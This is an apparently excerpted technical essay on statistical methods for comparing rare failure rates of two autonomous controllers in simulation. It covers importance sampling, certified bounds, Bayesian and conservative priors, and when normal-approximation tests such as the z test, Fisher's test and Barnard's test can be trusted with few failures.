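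### Testing the difference between weighted rates

For each controller, the engineer lists one result per run: the weight if the run failed and 0 if it did not. The test statistic is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error,

$$z=\frac{\hat p_A-\hat p_B}{\sqrt{(s_A^2+s_B^2)/n}}$$

where $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ are the sample variances of the two lists. The threshold for a one-tailed test at 5% is again 1.645.

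In the storm example, putting half the runs in storms reduces the number needed for 80% power from 37,100 per controller to about 710, roughly a 50-fold reduction. The test still requires a few dozen failures, and these runs produce about 36 with the baseline and 18 with the candidate, almost the same as in the plain design.

Fisher's and Boschloo's exact tests no longer apply because they treat every failure as equal, while here a failure in ordinary weather counts 99 times as much as one in a storm. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, point out that standard binomial confidence bounds fail for the same reason. Testing the raw counts would instead show which controller would fail less often if storms occurred half the time. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a related bias that arises when testers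 count failures without allowing for how similar the scenarios are.

The $z$ test relies on a bell curve, which is a poor fit when a few heavy weights dominate the total. One check is to square the sum of the failures' weights and divide by the sum of their squares. A hundred equal weights give 100. If one of the hundred is 100 times as large as each of the others, the result is about 4, and the estimate is hardly more reliable than one based on four equally weighted failures.

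### Rockets and racing cars

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, used a related method to compare pairs of real designs. The method needs a graded score for how close each run came to failure. It starts from ordinary runs, moves the sample step by step towards runs that came closer to failure, estimates how much rarer each step is than the last, and multiplies the ratios. If one run in ten passes within 5 metres of an obstacle, one in ten of those passes within 1 metre, and one in ten of those hits it, the collision rate is 1 in 1,000, but no step estimates anything rarer than 1 in 10. A graded score is safer to use here than in N-SCORE because it only guides the sampling, and the final estimate is still a rate of actual failures.

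One comparison involved two designs for a rocket that has to land within 15 metres of a target in gusty wind. The first design failed about 2.3 times in 100,000 landings, and the second about 24 times. With the same amount of computing, plain simulation could show that the second design's failure rate was above 10 in 100,000, but only the new method could confidently show that the first design's rate was above the limit of 1 in 100,000.

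The other comparison was between two neural-network drivers with almost identical average scores in a racing game, 903 and 899. Sinha and colleagues defined a failure as a score of 150 or less. AttentionAgentRacer failed about 25 times in a million races and WorldModelRacer about 9.5 times. Plain simulation could not tell them apart at such low scores, but bridge sampling favoured WorldModelRacer. However, the errors that Sinha and colleagues report imply that a single evaluation of each driver would give a $z$ of only about 1.2, while averaging ten evaluations would raise it to about 4.

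With the same amount of computing, bridge sampling reduced the variance by a factor of about 5 for one racing driver, 8 for the other, 11 for the weaker rocket and 108 for the stronger one. But in an artificial problem where Sinha and colleagues could vary the failure rate, plain simulation was more efficient when failures were more common than about 1 in 1,000. The controllers in the running example fail at close to that rate, so 37,100 plain runs may be the simpler choice unless the dangerous conditions are already known, as the storms were.

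### When the candidate fails somewhere new

Engineers usually know how the old controller fails, so they build the proposal distribution around those failures. The new controller may avoid those failures but introduce others in conditions that the proposal rarely samples. This problem matters less when an engineer estimates only one controller's failure rate.

Suppose the candidate fails in only 2% of storm runs but also in 20% of runs with a low sun, which make up another 1% of real use. Its true failure rate is 0.0022, more than twice the baseline's. The engineer, who knows only about storms, devotes 99% of 1,000 runs to them and draws the other 1% from the operational profile. The results will usually look like this:

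| | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 0.0010 | 0.0022 |
| Storm failures in 1,000 runs | 99 | 20 |
| Low-sun failures in 1,000 runs | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated failure rate | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |
| Standard error | 0.0001 | 0.00004 |

The value of $z$ is about 7.6, which is overwhelming evidence in favor of the more dangerous controller. This happens in 98% of such experiments, because on average only one low-sun run turns up in ten experiments. In the other 2%, the candidate fails in a low-sun run, and that single failure, with a weight of 100, raises the estimated failure rate to about 10%. The estimate is unbiased, since it is correct when averaged over all experiments, but that does not protect the engineer from this error. The standard error does not help either, because it reflects only the failures that occurred.

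Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, proved that in a simple setting an estimate can be far too low while its apparent error stays small. A disturbance follows a bell curve, the system fails if the disturbance is too high or too low, and the proposal distribution is centred on the upper threshold. With thresholds 4 standard deviations above the mean and 3 below, the estimate settles on the probability of the upper tail alone, which is about 43 times too low. In one of their experiments, a simple adaptive method found only one of two failure regions, and its estimates were about 50% too low with a reported error below 5%.

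Repeating an evaluation doesn't necessarily reveal that it misses some kinds of failure, because the estimates can agree closely and still be too low. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) tested several methods on a simulated pendulum that can fall to the left or the right. The cross-entropy method, which adjusts a simple proposal distribution in stages towards failures, learned to push the pendulum in only one direction. Over ten trials, its estimates averaged 54% below the true failure rate, with a spread of just 5 percentage points.

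If a method misses half the failures of both controllers, the estimated ratio of their failure rates is still correct. If it misses a failure mode only in the baseline, the baseline looks more reliable than it is. This can lead the engineer to reject a better candidate, but it cannot lead them to accept a worse one. In a one-tailed test, the main concern is therefore failure modes missed in the candidate, since these can make a worse controller look better.

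### Keeping some plain simulation

The simplest protection is to draw a substantial share of the runs from the operational profile, giving what statisticians call a defensive mixture. If a fraction $a$ of the runs comes from the targeted proposal and the rest from the profile, every condition is at least $1-a$ times as likely as under the profile alone, so no weight can exceed $1/(1-a)$. If half the runs come from the profile, the largest possible weight is 2, compared with 100 in the low-sun example.

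In 10,000 runs of each controller from such a half-and-half mixture, the baseline should fail about 505 times, all in storms. The candidate should fail 101 times in storms and 10 times in low sun. The weighted estimates are then about right, at 0.0010 for the baseline and 0.0022 for the candidate, and the $z$ test doesn't lead to adopting the candidate. Fisher's test on the raw counts, 505 failures against 111, would still lead to adopting it.

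The plain share of runs has to be large enough to find an unknown failure mode by chance. If the candidate otherwise fails once in 2,000 runs, a hidden mode that adds another failure per 2,000 runs would cancel its advantage over the baseline. Ruling out such a mode at 95% confidence takes about 6,000 plain runs of the candidate with no failure outside storms, by the rule of three. With these runs included, the reduction in the candidate's runs in the storm example falls from fiftyfold to about sixfold.

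Uesato and colleagues suggest running the plain and weighted estimates side by side, and using the plain one if it has found at least several failures. This takes at most twice as many runs as plain simulation. They also expect a network trained on weaker agents to predict too many failures rather than too few, which reduces the risk of neglecting a dangerous condition. But they acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like those of its weaker versions.

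### A separate proposal for each controller

The $z$ test doesn't require the two controllers to share a proposal. The engineer can build one proposal from the baseline's failures and another from the candidate's, and weight each set of results accordingly. This may be necessary because controllers can fail in different ways. Among the racing drivers, AttentionAgentRacer had two distinct kinds of failure and WorldModelRacer had one.

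Building the second proposal requires first finding the candidate's own failures. Search methods such as adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely path to a failure, can help. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* applies this method to TCAS, the established standard for warning pilots of other aircraft, and ACAS X, its intended replacement. The search runs both systems in simulation and looks for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS succeeds. A proposal based on TCAS would be most likely to miss these failures. The search doesn't measure how often they occur, so it can't show which system is safer.

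*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of two search methods on a commercial self-driving truck system: adaptive stress testing and a method that generates failures with a diffusion model. Both found failures where plain simulation found none. Earlier demonstrations of such learned methods used simpler academic driving programs.

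Other recent work tries to cover several kinds of failure at once. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) builds proposal distributions for systems whose failures lie in separate regions. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) scores a generator of simulated crashes on coverage, which is how much of the variety of true failures its crashes capture. Computing this score requires a sample of true failures, which an engineer is least likely to have when the controller is very safe.

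Long runs can also make the weights very uneven, because small errors in the proposal compound at each time step. A simulated flight may include a separate disturbance at each of 200 time steps, and the weight of the whole run is the product of 200 ratios. If each ratio is 0.9, the weight is less than one billionth.

Delecki and colleagues address this by making the proposal depend on the system's current state. At each step, a neural network takes the state as input (such as the pendulum's angle and speed) and outputs the distribution of the next disturbance. The program simulates a batch of runs, retrains the network mainly on those that come close to failure, and repeats. The network only has to learn which push is dangerous in the current state, instead of planning 200 pushes in advance.

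They tested the method on four systems, with ten trials of 50,000 runs each. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true failure rate, and its spread across trials:

| System | True failure rate | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 in 51,000 | −39 ± 99 | −54 ± 5 | −4 ± 6 |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 1 in 17,000 | +15 ± 36 | −22 ± 11 | −2 ± 13 |
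| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 1 in 45,000 | +30 ± 55 | −18 ± 50 | −5 ± 27 |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 1 in 15,000 | +39 ± 88 | +63 ± 175 | +6 ± 10 |

In the pendulum test, the new method sampled falls in both directions. In the aircraft test, it sampled intruders both above and below the aircraft, while the cross-entropy method tended to sample those below. With errors of this size, an engineer could usually detect a halved failure rate, though less reliably in the aircraft test, where the spread was 27 percentage points. Delecki and colleagues could verify their results only because they had also run 10 million plain simulations of each system. An engineer who could run that many for both controllers would not need importance sampling.

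### Certified bounds

Some researchers replace the estimate with an upper bound that carries a guarantee. Dietrich and colleagues use a defensive mixture for this. Let $W$ be the largest possible weight, $s^2$ the sample variance of the weighted results and $\beta$ the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Then with probability at least $1-\beta$,

$$p\;\le\;\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\beta)}{n}}+\frac{7W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)}$$

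The bound doesn't assume a normal distribution and holds for any number of runs. It also holds when there are failure modes the engineer hasn't seen, because its last term allows for them. DNV, the assurance company that co-wrote the paper, stresses in its plain-language account, *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, that the guarantee also depends on a realistic simulator and the right operational profile.

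When failures are rare, making that last term small enough takes many runs. With half the runs plain and $\beta$ at 5%, the term is about 17 divided by the number of runs. Getting it below 0.0005, the difference between the two controllers in the running example, takes about 34,000 runs, nearly as many as the ordinary two-proportion test needs. In a simulated drone flight with a failure rate of about 0.0137, Dietrich and colleagues obtained an upper bound of 0.0138 from a million runs, compared with 0.0143 from plain simulation. On a simpler braking problem, their bound approached the true rate much faster than the bound from plain simulation did.

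Arief and colleagues get stronger guarantees by assuming more about how the system fails. They suppose that if a condition causes a failure, every more extreme condition does too, so any condition milder than one already observed to be safe must also be safe. They use a neural network to draw a boundary around the remaining conditions, wide enough to include every possible failure, and estimate the probability of the enclosed region with importance sampling. This gives an upper bound on the failure rate, and a mirror-image procedure gives a lower bound.

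They applied this to a car following another car that randomly changed its acceleration every four seconds. About 1,000 runs, taking 400 seconds, would be enough to assess whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million, while plain simulation would take 3.7 months. The assumption is plausible in this case because harder braking by the car in front makes a crash more likely, and plots of the crash region supported it. The assumption would be wrong for a controller that works in bright sun and darkness but fails at dusk.

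An engineer could use such bounds to compare controllers by adopting the candidate only if its upper bound is below the baseline's lower bound. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of wrongly adopting the candidate is at most 5%. The bounds must also be tight to detect a real improvement. In another experiment by Arief and colleagues, on a random walk, the upper bounds were up to 2.5 times the true probability. If a candidate fails once in 2,000 runs, a bound that loose would be 1 in 800, which is above the baseline's true rate of 1 in 1,000.

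*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) also objects that comparing upper bounds on prototypes' risks means far less than comparing the risks themselves, because prototypes often perform so similarly. Its method, Deep Importance Sampling, keeps the learned boundary but estimates the failure rate itself, and reaches a relative error of 10% with 43 times fewer runs than plain simulation. But the engineer gives up the guarantee, and with it the protection against a failure region that the network has missed.

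## Stating a probability that the new controller is safer

With Bayesian inference, the engineer can calculate the probability that $p_B$ is below $p_A$ given the counts, which a p-value does not give. The engineer starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the counts to get a posterior distribution.

An engineer can use this probability directly to decide whether to install the new controller. If installing a controller that is no safer is 19 times as bad as rejecting a safer one, the engineer should install the new controller when the probability that it is safer exceeds 95%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The prior can also include evidence from outside the experiment, such as old simulation logs.

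### From failure counts to a probability

Most engineers would choose a beta distribution as the prior, because updating it takes only addition. If the prior is Beta($a$, $b$), then after $x$ failures in $n$ runs the posterior is Beta($a+x$, $b+n-x$). The prior works like $a$ imaginary failures and $b$ imaginary successes. With $a=b=1$, the prior is uniform, so every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

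To compare the controllers, a program can draw many pairs of rates from the two posteriors and count how often the candidate's is lower. When failures are rare there is also a formula, which Doi (2016), in *Bayesian index of superiority and the p-value of the conditional test*, derives for Poisson counts. With equal numbers of runs it becomes

$$P(p_B<p_A)\approx I_{1/2}(a+x_B,\;a+x_A)$$

where $I_{1/2}(u,v)$ is the probability that a Beta($u$, $v$) variable is below one-half. With uniform priors, this equals the chance of getting more than $x_B$ heads in $x_A+x_B+1$ coin tosses. If the baseline fails three times and the candidate never, that means at least one head in four tosses, so the probability is 15/16, or about 0.94. If neither fails, it is exactly 0.5, however many runs the engineer has done.

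Other priors give different answers:

| Prior | 0 against 0 | 3 against 0 | 37 against 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform ($a=1$) | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Jeffreys ($a=1/2$) | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Sceptical ($a=5$) | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The Jeffreys prior is another standard choice for people who want to assume little. With a threshold of 0.95, a candidate with 0 failures against the other controller's 3 passes under the Jeffreys prior but not under the uniform prior, although both are supposed to be neutral. The sceptical prior suits an engineer who is 90% sure beforehand that neither controller fails more than three times as often as the other, and who would need to see 7 failures against 0 to reach 0.95. With 37 failures against 19, the choice of prior makes little difference to the result.

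The first two priors treat the controllers' failure rates as unrelated, so learning the baseline's rate would not change the rate expected of the candidate. But the rates are surely related when the controllers are two versions of the same driving software in the same simulator. Howard (1998), in *The 2 × 2 Table*, argues that assuming unrelated rates is often unrealistic, and finds that even a mild belief that the rates are related makes the conclusions from small samples much more cautious.

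Earlier evidence can lower the probability as well as raise it. Doi describes a prior that gives old counts a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the baseline failed 100 times in 100,000 runs on last year's simulator. With a weight of 0.1, those runs count as 10 failures in 10,000. Each controller then gets 1,000 new runs, and the baseline fails 3 times while the candidate never fails. The probability that the candidate is safer is 0.70, compared with 0.94 without the old runs, because the old runs suggest that the baseline was unlucky in the new ones.

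### The real error rate of a 95% rule

The false positive rate of a rule such as "install the candidate if the probability exceeds 0.95" depends on the prior and can exceed 5%. With uniform priors, equal numbers of runs and rare failures, the posterior probability that the candidate is not safer equals the mid-p value, so the rule is equivalent to the mid-p test. If both controllers have a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the false positive rate under uniform priors is 0.7% for 1,000 runs each and 4.9% for 10,000. Under Jeffreys priors, it is 3.1% for 1,000 runs each and 6.5% for 3,000.

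An optimistic prior is more harmful. Suppose the design team expresses its confidence in the candidate by adding two imaginary baseline failures to a uniform prior, which makes the starting probability that the candidate is safer 0.875. Two real baseline failures and no candidate failures are then enough to install the candidate, and the error rate with 1,000 runs each is about 10%. A team that starts above 0.95 would install the candidate without running it.

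Repeated checking also raises the error rate, as it does with p-values. With uniform priors and a check after every failure, the error rate reaches 9.4% by the seventh failure. The posterior probability is the same whether or not the engineer checked earlier, which many Bayesians consider an advantage of the method.

Bayesians can reply that the 5% is a limit on the share of adopted candidates that are no safer. That is true if the candidates resemble the ones the prior describes, but the share can be higher if they don't. Suppose half of a team's candidates halve the current failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and the other half leave it unchanged. With 10,000 runs of each controller and uniform priors, the rule adopts 35% of the safer candidates and 4.9% of the rest, so about one adopted candidate in eight is no safer.

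### When the prior decides

The standard objection is that with so few failures, the probability depends mostly on the prior. If neither controller fails in the test, any preference the engineer still has is one they held before it. A regulator who does not share the prior has no reason to accept the conclusion.

Defenders point out that the alternative is a test with almost no power. In the running example, with 1,000 runs of each controller, Fisher's test detects the improvement 0.2% of the time. The engineer still has to choose a controller, and will rely on design reviews and experience. Stating a prior at least lets other people examine those judgements.

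This defence works only if evidence supports the prior. Neutral priors barely help. In the same 1,000 runs, an engineer following the 0.95 rule adopts the better candidate 1.2% of the time with uniform priors and 5% of the time with Jeffreys priors. Any real reduction in the number of runs has to come from information the engineer already had, and the dispute is then about how good that information is.

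### Assuming only what one can defend

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object to full priors for a related reason. An assessor may have grounds for saying "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this goal", but not for specifying the exact shape of the prior distribution, which can strongly affect the result when there are few failures. In conservative Bayesian inference, their method, the assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable conclusion.

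Suppose the assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most a goal $\varepsilon$, and wants to show that it is below a less demanding limit $p$. If testing produces no failures, the worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the limit. A much worse system would soon fail and give itself away, whereas one just above the limit can survive a long test. Reaching confidence $c$ then takes about

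$$n=\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

failure-free runs or miles.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. The limit is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is 100 times lower. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it meets the limit, compared with 275 million in the RAND report. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. For a simulated controller with a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a goal of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives about 830 failure-free runs for an assessor who starts out 90% sure, compared with 2,995 without a prior. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

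The saving disappears once failures occur. With 43 deaths, showing a rate below 0.87 per 100 million miles takes 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion under a uniform prior. Most of that gap comes from Zhao and colleagues' assumption that no car can have a death rate below $10^{-15}$ per mile, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. The worst prior moves its 90% probability down to this floor, where even one death would be nearly impossible, so every death is strong evidence for the bad alternative. A floor of $10^{-12}$ would cut the requirement to about 45 billion miles, but no road test could tell the two floors apart.

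An assumption that is conservative for one measure can be optimistic for another. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for a confidence bound is not the worst case for the expected failure rate, and that using one in place of the other gives results that are too favourable. Salako and Muhammad (2026) find a similar problem with logged data in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. If logs record that a safety monitor failed, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a hazard, an assessor who tries to use them conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

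### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Engineers usually expect a new system to be no worse than the one it replaces. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, examine how much that expectation helps in assessing the new system's reliability. They express it as a single probability that the new system fails no more often than the old one, and assume nothing else about the new system.

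A small doubt about whether the new system is safer can greatly raise its expected failure probability. Suppose the old system fails with probability exactly 0.001 per demand, and the assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new system is only as good as the old one if the assessor is right, and fails on every demand if the assessor is wrong. Its expected failure probability is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.10, which is about 100 times the old system's.

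Testing removes most of this pessimism quickly, since a system that always fails cannot pass even one test. The next table keeps the 90% belief but makes the assessor only 99% sure that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001:

| Failure-free tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 |

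The figure never falls below 0.001, because "no worse" includes "exactly as good", and the assessor cannot rule that out from a long record without failures. To get a lower figure, the assessor needs grounds for thinking that the old system may be much better than 0.001, or even free of faults.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that an assessor who uses what is known about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one will be too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 failure-free tests of the new system, this prior gives an expected failure rate of 9 per million, but the highest expected rate consistent with the assessor's beliefs is 26 per million. The rates differ because a new system that is no worse than the old one could still be moderately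 unreliable if the old one was very unreliable, and tests are less likely to expose a moderately unreliable system.

Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea to software updates. In their example, version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to give 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse than A, B needs no testing. If the assessor is 99% certain, B needs about 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than A, because the assessor had a direct belief that A met its goal but knows B only through the comparison with A. More miles for A strengthen the case for B at first but eventually weaken it. A nearly perfect record makes it more likely that A was exceptionally good, and the worst prior then assigns the assessor's doubt to the possibility that B is less safe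 than A.

How confident an engineer can be that the new controller is safer depends on what changed. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) discuss several cases in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. If the engineer adds an independent safety monitor, the new system should fail only where the old one did, which is a strong argument that it is safer. A bug fix is weaker evidence, because fixes sometimes introduce new bugs, and records from past projects can show how often. Retraining a learned controller is weaker evidence still, because it can change the controller's behaviour in every situation.

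Evidence also loses much of its value when the driving conditions change rather than the software. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car moving from winter to summer driving. They calculate that, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

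In the running example, the replacement argument can support at most the claim that the candidate is as safe as the baseline. The baseline's failure rate, estimated from its logs, is close to 1 in 1,000. A belief that the candidate is no worse cannot bring its worst-case expected failure rate below that figure, however many runs it completes without failing. Equal safety may be enough to justify installing the candidate if it is faster or cheaper. Claiming that it halves the failure rate still requires observing the difference in failures or defending a stronger prior.

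## How few failures the normal approximation can stand

Suppose both controllers get the same number of runs, in the thousands, and the baseline fails three times while the candidate never fails. With a uniform prior, the probability that the candidate is safer is 0.94. The tests that use no prior disagree sharply about the same counts:

| Test | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|
| Two-proportion z test | 0.042 |
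| Barnard's test, ranking results by z | 0.049 |
| Fisher's test | 0.125 |

At an alpha of 5%, the engineer would adopt the candidate under either of the first two tests and keep the baseline under the third. The z test's normal approximation accounts for only a small part of the gap here, although textbooks warn against relying on it when failures are this few.

### Three failures against none

The z statistic is $3/\sqrt3 = 1.73$, which a standard normal variable exceeds 4.2% of the time. Fisher's test takes the total of three failures as given, and three coin tosses all go the same chosen way one time in eight. Barnard's test lets the total vary and, when failures are rare, takes the worst case over the common Poisson mean $\lambda$ of the two counts:

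$$p=\max_\lambda\,P\!\left(\frac{X_A-X_B}{\sqrt{X_A+X_B}}\ge\sqrt3\right)$$

The maximum is 4.9%, reached when each controller is expected to fail about 2.1 times. This probability is exact, and the z test's p-value is within 0.007 of it. The other 0.076 of the gap between the z test and Fisher's test arises because Fisher's test conditions on the total number of failures. Once the total is three, an equally safe candidate has a one in eight chance of having no failures. But a total of three occurs in at most 22% of comparisons, and a smaller total can't produce a result this strong. Barnard's test includes the comparisons with smaller totals when calculating the probability, while Fisher's test leaves them out.

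The normal approximation can also reproduce Fisher's answer if Yates' continuity correction is applied. With equal runs, the correction subtracts one failure from the difference, which gives $(3-1)/\sqrt3 = 1.15$ and a p-value of 0.124, almost exactly Fisher's one in eight. Martín Andrés, Sánchez Quevedo and colleagues (2005) explain in *On the Validity Condition of the Chi-Squared Test in 2×2 Tables* that this correction is right only for approximating Fisher's test. (The chi-squared statistic for two proportions is essentially the square of z.) To approximate Barnard's test, they use a much smaller correction, which is 0.002 of a failure with 1,000 runs each.

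Boschloo's test also lets the total vary, but with thousands of runs it stays close to Fisher's and gives about 0.12.

### Where the rules of thumb come from

The usual advice is to use the z test only if each controller has at least 5 expected failures, or 10 in stricter versions. A controller's expected failures are its share of the observed total if both fail equally often, so three failures against none gives 1.5 expected failures each.

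A large number of runs does not satisfy the rule if failures are rare enough. If two controllers each fail once in 10 million runs on average, a million runs of each give only 0.1 expected failures per controller. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) shows that the normal approximation can be somewhat inaccurate even when the expected count is comfortably large. For an event with a probability of one in a million, 15 million trials produce 15 events on average, but the standard 95% interval based on the normal approximation contains the true probability only 91.9% of the time. The Wilson interval, which also uses the normal approximation but doesn't take its variance from the observed proportion alone, contains it 94.9% of the time.

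The numbers 5 and 10 have weak support. Martín Andrés and colleagues trace the 5 to Ronald Fisher in 1925 and attribute "5 or 2" to William Cochran in 1954, while The Analysis Factor's *Chi-Square Test of Independence Rule of Thumb* credits Cochran with 10. Other authors used 1 or 2. Martín Andrés and colleagues write that most of these figures were opinions based on partial results.

Even when a comparison satisfies the rule, the tests can give p-values on opposite sides of 5%. The Handbook of Biological Statistics gives an example of torn knee ligaments, with 9 injuries on one side and 2 on the other, where the expected count was 5.5 on each side. The two-tailed chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.035, and the exact binomial test gives 0.065.

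Martín Andrés and colleagues compared the approximate and exact p-values for every possible table of a given size, instead of relying on opinion. They accepted the approximation if, for example, it gave between 3% and 7% when the exact value was 5%. For one-tailed tests on two equal groups of up to 100, the approximation to Barnard's test failed only when the total was one or two events. With groups of 100 and 500, it could still fail at a total of 36 events. Their general rules, which leave a margin for larger samples, require more than 4.5 expected events in each group if the groups are equal, and more than 14.8 in the group with fewer expected events if they are not.

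The requirement is even stricter for approximating Fisher's test. In *On the minimum expected quantity for the validity of the chi-squared test*, Martin Andres and Herranz Tejedor (2000) give a very conservative minimum of 35.53 expected events for a one-tailed test. They found the traditional minimum of 5 adequate only for small samples in which one pair of totals is nearly equal.

### Why equal runs help so much

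A count of rare failures is lopsided. It can't fall below zero, but it can occasionally be much higher than its mean. The z test compares two such counts, and with equal runs their lopsidedness cancels. If both controllers fail with probability $p$, the third central moment of the difference, which measures its skewness, is

$$p(1-p)(1-2p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A^2}-\frac{1}{n_B^2}\right)$$

This is zero when $n_A = n_B$, however small $p$ is. The distribution of the difference is then symmetric, but it is still not normal, since the difference can only change by whole failures.

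The next table gives the exact false-positive rates and power of the one-tailed tests at the 5% level. The false-positive columns are for two controllers that each fail once in 1,000 runs, and the power columns are for the running example, in which the candidate fails half as often as the other controller.

| Runs each | False positives, z | False positives, Fisher | Power by formula | Real power, z | Real power, Fisher |
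|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 0.1% | 11% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 5.0% | 0.8% | 14% | 13% | 2.1% |
| 5,000 | 5.2% | 2.3% | 23% | 23% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 4.9% | 3.2% | 36% | 36% | 28% |

When failures are rare and both controllers get the same number of runs, the z test's false-positive rate peaks at about 5.2%, when each controller is expected to fail about five times. With two expected failures each, far fewer than any textbook rule requires, the rate is almost exactly 5%. With fewer than two, it falls below 5% because the counts are seldom large enough to reject the null hypothesis.

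The power formula becomes inaccurate sooner. At 1,000 runs per controller, it gives 11%, more than twice the z test's real power and about fifty times that of Fisher's test. The formula assumes that z varies smoothly around its expected value, but 22% of these comparisons produce no failures, which leaves z undefined. The z test rejects the null hypothesis almost only when the baseline fails at least three times and the candidate never fails. The chance of that is 0.080 × 0.607, or 4.9%. From 5,000 runs per controller upwards, the formula is accurate for the z test, but an engineer who plans with it and then reports Fisher's test will have less power than intended.

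### When the candidate gets more runs

Now give the candidate $m$ runs for every run of the baseline. When failures are rare, the statistic becomes

$$z=\frac{m\,x_A-x_B}{\sqrt{m\,(x_A+x_B)}}$$

With $m=10$, one baseline failure and no candidate failures give $z=\sqrt{10}=3.16$, for which the normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.0008. But if the controllers are equally safe, that failure had a 1 in 11 chance of occurring in a baseline run, so the exact conditional p-value is 0.091. With equal numbers of runs and no candidate failures, a z of 3.16 requires ten baseline failures, for which Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1/1,024.

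The skewness no longer cancels. The candidate's estimated rate hardly varies, because it comes from ten times as many runs, and nearly all the chance variation comes from the baseline's count, which is usually 0 and sometimes 1. The long tail points towards "the baseline is worse", which is the finding that puts a new controller into service. The z test's largest false-positive rates for rare failures are then:

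| Stated alpha | Equal runs | Ten times as many candidate runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.2% | 8.4% |
| 1% | about 1% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | about 0.1% | 3.7% |

At a 5% significance level, the normal approximation distorts the false-positive rate only modestly. At 0.1%, the real rate can be 37 times the stated one, because the test rejects after a single baseline failure if the candidate has none. The worst case occurs when the expected number of baseline failures is only about 0.1, as with 100 baseline runs and 1,000 candidate runs of controllers that both fail once in 1,000 runs. With ten times as many runs of each, the real rate is still 0.8%, eight times the stated rate.

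If the baseline has the extra runs instead, the long tail points the other way and the test becomes conservative. With ten times as many baseline runs and about three expected candidate failures, the false-positive rate at the 5% level is about 3.4%. So the excess false positives come from testing a new controller at length against a short record of the old one, not from reusing a large log of old baseline runs.

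*The sizes of the three popular asymptotic tests for testing homogeneity* (2006) found the same pattern by computing real error rates from every possible outcome. With unequal groups, the error rates peaked where the common probability was close to 0 or 1, and were near the stated level almost everywhere else. A researcher who checks the test only at probabilities far from 0 and 1 would miss the problem. The study also confirmed numerically the theoretical result that the worst-case error rate never falls below the stated level, even as the samples grow without limit.

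Its most extreme case was the chi-squared test with continuity correction, with severely unequal groups and a very small probability, where the real error rate was at least 87.7% at a nominal 5%. The likely cause is the correction, which is meant to make the test more cautious. It subtracts a fixed amount from the size of the difference, and the formula then squares the result. If the difference is smaller than that amount, the subtraction gives a negative number, and squaring it produces apparent evidence of a large difference.

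Kang and Ahn (2008), in *Tests for the homogeneity of two binomial proportions*, likewise call the ordinary tests unreliable for extremely unequal groups and offer conditional and unconditional exact tests as alternatives. But imbalance can make the exact tests highly conservative too. *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) compared several exact tests at a 2.5% level and found this problem in all of them with groups of 4 and 16.

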